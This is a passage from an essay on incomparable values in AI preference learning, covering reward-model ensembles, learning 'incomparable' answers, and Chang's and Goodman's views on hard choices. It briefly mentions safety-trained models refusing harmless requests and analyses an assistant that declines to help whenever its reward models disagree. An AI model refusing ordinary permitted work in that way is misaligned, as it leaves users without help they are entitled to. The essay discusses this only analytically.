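Model 1 scores Lisbon higher and Model 2 scores Barcelona higher, so the ensemble does not rank them. Both models score a slightly cheaper Lisbon option above the original, but Model 2 still scores it below Barcelona, so the ensemble does not rank it against Barcelona either. The ensemble therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern, which a single score cannot. If the discount is large enough, both models score Lisbon higher and the ensemble ranks it first.

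The ensemble replaces a single exchange rate between architecture and money with a range. A point of architecture is worth two thirds of a point of money in Model 1 and one and a half points in Model 2. Outside that range, a gain in one value still makes up for a loss in the other.

A Pareto front amounts to an ensemble that allows every positive weighting, so it cannot rank preventing the Holocaust above a piece of cake, but an ensemble with a narrower range of weights can. An ensemble almost never rates two options as equal. These two models, for example, both rate two cities as equal only if the cities have identical scores on money and on architecture.

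### Where the range ends

The models at the ends of the range determine whether the ensemble ranks two cities. If the 40% and 60% models agree, so does every model in between, because each city's total changes at a constant rate as the weight changes. The ensemble ranks Lisbon, the cheaper city, above Barcelona once Lisbon's money score passes 9.5. If the range started at 39%, the score would need to pass 9.7, and if it started at 35%, even the maximum score of 10 would not be enough.

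Wang does not say who should choose those ends. Wang objects that relying on a few experts to label hard choices would lack democratic legitimacy, but the same objection applies to letting a few engineers decide which weights are permissible. Using every rater's weights would be more democratic, but a single rater with extreme views could then block most rankings. This approach would also treat disagreement between people as incomparability.

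The ends of the range also create a sharp cutoff. Lisbon is not better than Barcelona with a money score of 9.49, but it is with 9.51. Degrees of incomparability make the change look less abrupt. If the permissible weights are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, the original Lisbon option beats Barcelona on half of them, the slightly cheaper one on 69%, and one with a money score of 9.4 on 97%. A system could report these shares instead of just "incomparable", but the range would still begin and end at exact numbers.

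Going further and treating "almost better" as "better" would be risky. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that almost-better relations can form a cycle, just as majority preferences can even when each rater is consistent. With enough values and options, even a rule that requires 99% agreement can produce a cycle, though a rule that requires unanimity cannot.

Hájek and Rabinowicz introduced degrees of commensurability to block an argument in population ethics that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, reply that the proposal avoids that conclusion only by creating other serious problems.

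### Learning which choices are hard

A developer might set the range from evidence about which choices people find hard, but forced choices obscure that evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time. Suppose a traveller's weight on money averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The traveller always picks the slightly cheaper Lisbon option over the original, but picks it over Barcelona only about 65% of the time. At the average weight, the cheaper Lisbon option scores 0.25 points higher than either alternative, so a Bradley–Terry model with those scores would predict the same split in both comparisons and make a perfectly rational traveller look error-prone.

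That matters for oversight. In the paper's model, an assistant can act, do nothing or defer to a person. It never defers if it is certain about what the person values and thinks the person makes mistakes. Letting the person answer "incomparable" removes this problem if the person is rational, because deferring is then never worse than acting or doing nothing.

Drago and colleagues work out how to learn from comparisons in which a person can say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's value minus the second's on each objective. The model gives each possible answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

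| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 + β |

The formula from Drago and colleagues can favor an option that is worse on one objective. They associate a clear preference with being better on every objective, but that stricter rule would again make cake incomparable with preventing the Holocaust. When the differences are large, α and β hardly matter in the formula. With γ at about 0.14, "first is better" then becomes the most likely answer once the first option's lead on one objective is more than 1.5 times its deficit on the other. The ensemble with weights from 40% to 60% follows the same rule, so a developer could in principle derive the range from people's answers instead of choosing it.

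This approach has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can have a convex loss, so training may not find the best solution. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of separate utilities fit the answers equally well. A developer could learn which choices people find hard and still have no reliable score for honesty.

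People may also press "incomparable" because they lack information. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A person whose friend has stopped replying may hesitate to open the friend's accounts because they don't know whether the friend is in danger. More facts would help that person, but not someone who knows the exact risk and still can't weigh it against the friend's privacy.

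Reward models can also disagree because they had too little training data. A developer could check for this by training several copies of the model for each weighting. Disagreement between copies with the same weights would suggest too little data. If those copies agreed with each other but not with copies trained on other weights, the values would be in conflict. The check works only if the underlying scores measure different things. Refitting ArmoRM's weights barely changed its choices, so an ensemble of reweighted ArmoRMs might agree on nearly everything, even where the values conflict.

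Wang also distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimization, which looks for choices that do well across a continuous range of weights, on the assumption that one weighting is correct. Under a unanimity rule, the two would give the same verdicts, since only the ends of the range matter. But only robust optimization implies that a developer whose models disagree should keep looking for the correct weighting.

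There is little evidence that any of this works. Wang did not test the ensemble, and Drago and colleagues illustrate their method on a small simulated grid. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports 1,000 simulations, but the person in them had a single utility, so they tested uncertainty rather than incomplete preferences. None of the three tested whether a chat assistant's reward models can recognize replies that people find incomparable.

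### Who should make a hard choice

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that current AI design "makes no room for hard choices", meaning choices between options on a par. Some systems allow for uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but Chang thinks parity is different. In those other cases, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin, whereas the fact that options are on a par never makes a coin flip appropriate. Chang therefore thinks a machine facing such options should stop and wait for a person.

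Chang said in a 2025 talk, summarized in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, that the person makes a commitment that creates a new reason for the chosen option. A machine might predict this commitment, but Chang thinks only the person can make it. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up with the life the parents wanted.

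This argument is persuasive for decisions about one's own life but weaker when the choice affects someone else. A worried user may commit to opening a friend's accounts, but that commitment gives the friend no reason to accept the intrusion.

Chang is developing these ideas at Oxford in a project called the Parity Model. Chang co-leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project has a public grant for AI safety research and will run for one year using simplified "toy" models. One application is recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system would ask the hiring committee which values matter most, and the answer would shape the algorithm from then on. That last step needs care, because a commitment made for one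 vacancy could fix how the system weighs those values against each other for the next.

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces a system's results to one number, and no such number can represent options on a par. Goodman concludes that the reward hypothesis fails for hard choices. Methods that infer people's reward functions from their behaviour fail too, because a person may have no settled preference until the moment of choice.

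Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, and some of the most common conditions generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But a conflict between definitions does not show that they are on a par, since one may still be better for hiring.

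The argument about objective functions also proves less than Goodman claims. An objective function scores how well a system does its task, and that task can be recognizing hard choices. Drago and colleagues train their model against a single loss, yet it can answer "incomparable". The argument does apply to reinforcement learning that gives each reply one reward.

Wang criticizes both Chang and Goodman for not engaging with chatbots, which can readily describe a choice as hard, though Wang thinks they are only predicting what people would say. Wang also objects that Chang doesn't explain why machines must recognize hard choices when people have long relied on software that can't, and that neither philosopher offers a constructive proposal. The Oxford project partly answers this last objection.

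Wang cares about hard choices because experts could be certain, and agree, that no single set of weights is correct. A system that always acted on one set would then be misaligned with all of those experts. But Wang doubts that a person should always step in. A self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be dangerous, and Wang sees nothing wrong with picking a holiday at random. People can also resolve a hard choice by rethinking what they want. Wang argues that no current AI agent can revise its own objectives in that way, and that giving an agent this ability might make it harder to keep aligned.

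### Training without a ranking

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply, and an ensemble that declines to rank does not provide one. A developer could use each option's lowest score from any model in the ensemble. Lisbon and Barcelona would then tie at 6.2, and the slightly cheaper version of Lisbon would win with 6.4. This makes the ranking complete again, but it no longer shows that the choice was hard.

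Another approach is to train only on pairs where the models agree. The assistant would learn to prefer the slightly cheaper Lisbon option to the original but would learn nothing directly about Barcelona. It would still recommend each city with some probability, which would depend on the starting model and side effects of the rest of its training.

A developer could instead train the assistant to describe both options and ask the user to choose. This seems right for holidays, but the developer must still decide how much to reward questions compared with direct answers. If the reward for questions is too high, the assistant will also ask about easy choices, much as models trained heavily on safety refuse harmless requests.

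### Acting reveals a ranking

A single holiday booking is weak evidence that an assistant ranks one city above another, though a critic can object that any agent that has to act reveals a ranking. Over many bookings, an assistant that picked at random in hard choices would always take the slightly cheaper Lisbon over the original, but would choose each of them over Barcelona about half the time. An assistant that always booked the city with the highest score could not behave like this.

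The objection is much stronger against a system with a fixed default. Suppose an assistant declines to help whenever its reward models disagree about whether helping is better. It then helps only if every model scores helping higher than declining. It would make the same decisions with a single model that used the weighting least favourable to helping. The ensemble changes the assistant's behaviour only if disagreement leads to something else, such as a warning to the user or a review by a person.

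In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, McCay suggests that AI models may need to detect when they are comparing values that share no scale. A reader replied that every action has some chance of trading one such value against another, so an agent that took the idea seriously would never act.

This is a serious problem for an agent that allows every possible weighting, but limiting the range avoids most of it. Suppose a reply gains one point of usefulness but might lose ten points of privacy. If the chance of that loss is 1%, giving the reply scores higher than withholding it for any weight on usefulness between 40% and 60%, with the rest on privacy. The models rank the two options differently only if the chance is between about 7% and 15%.

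The same reader argued that incomparability gives no reason to choose either way, so if values might be comparable, only that possibility should guide action. An agent could follow this advice by averaging its weightings. With half the weight on each value, the slightly cheaper Lisbon would beat Barcelona by 6.75 to 6.5. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, however, a person facing incomparable options can have good reasons for both and no uniquely correct way to weigh them. An assistant that has to answer immediately could use the average and still tell the user that other reasonable weightings favour Barcelona.
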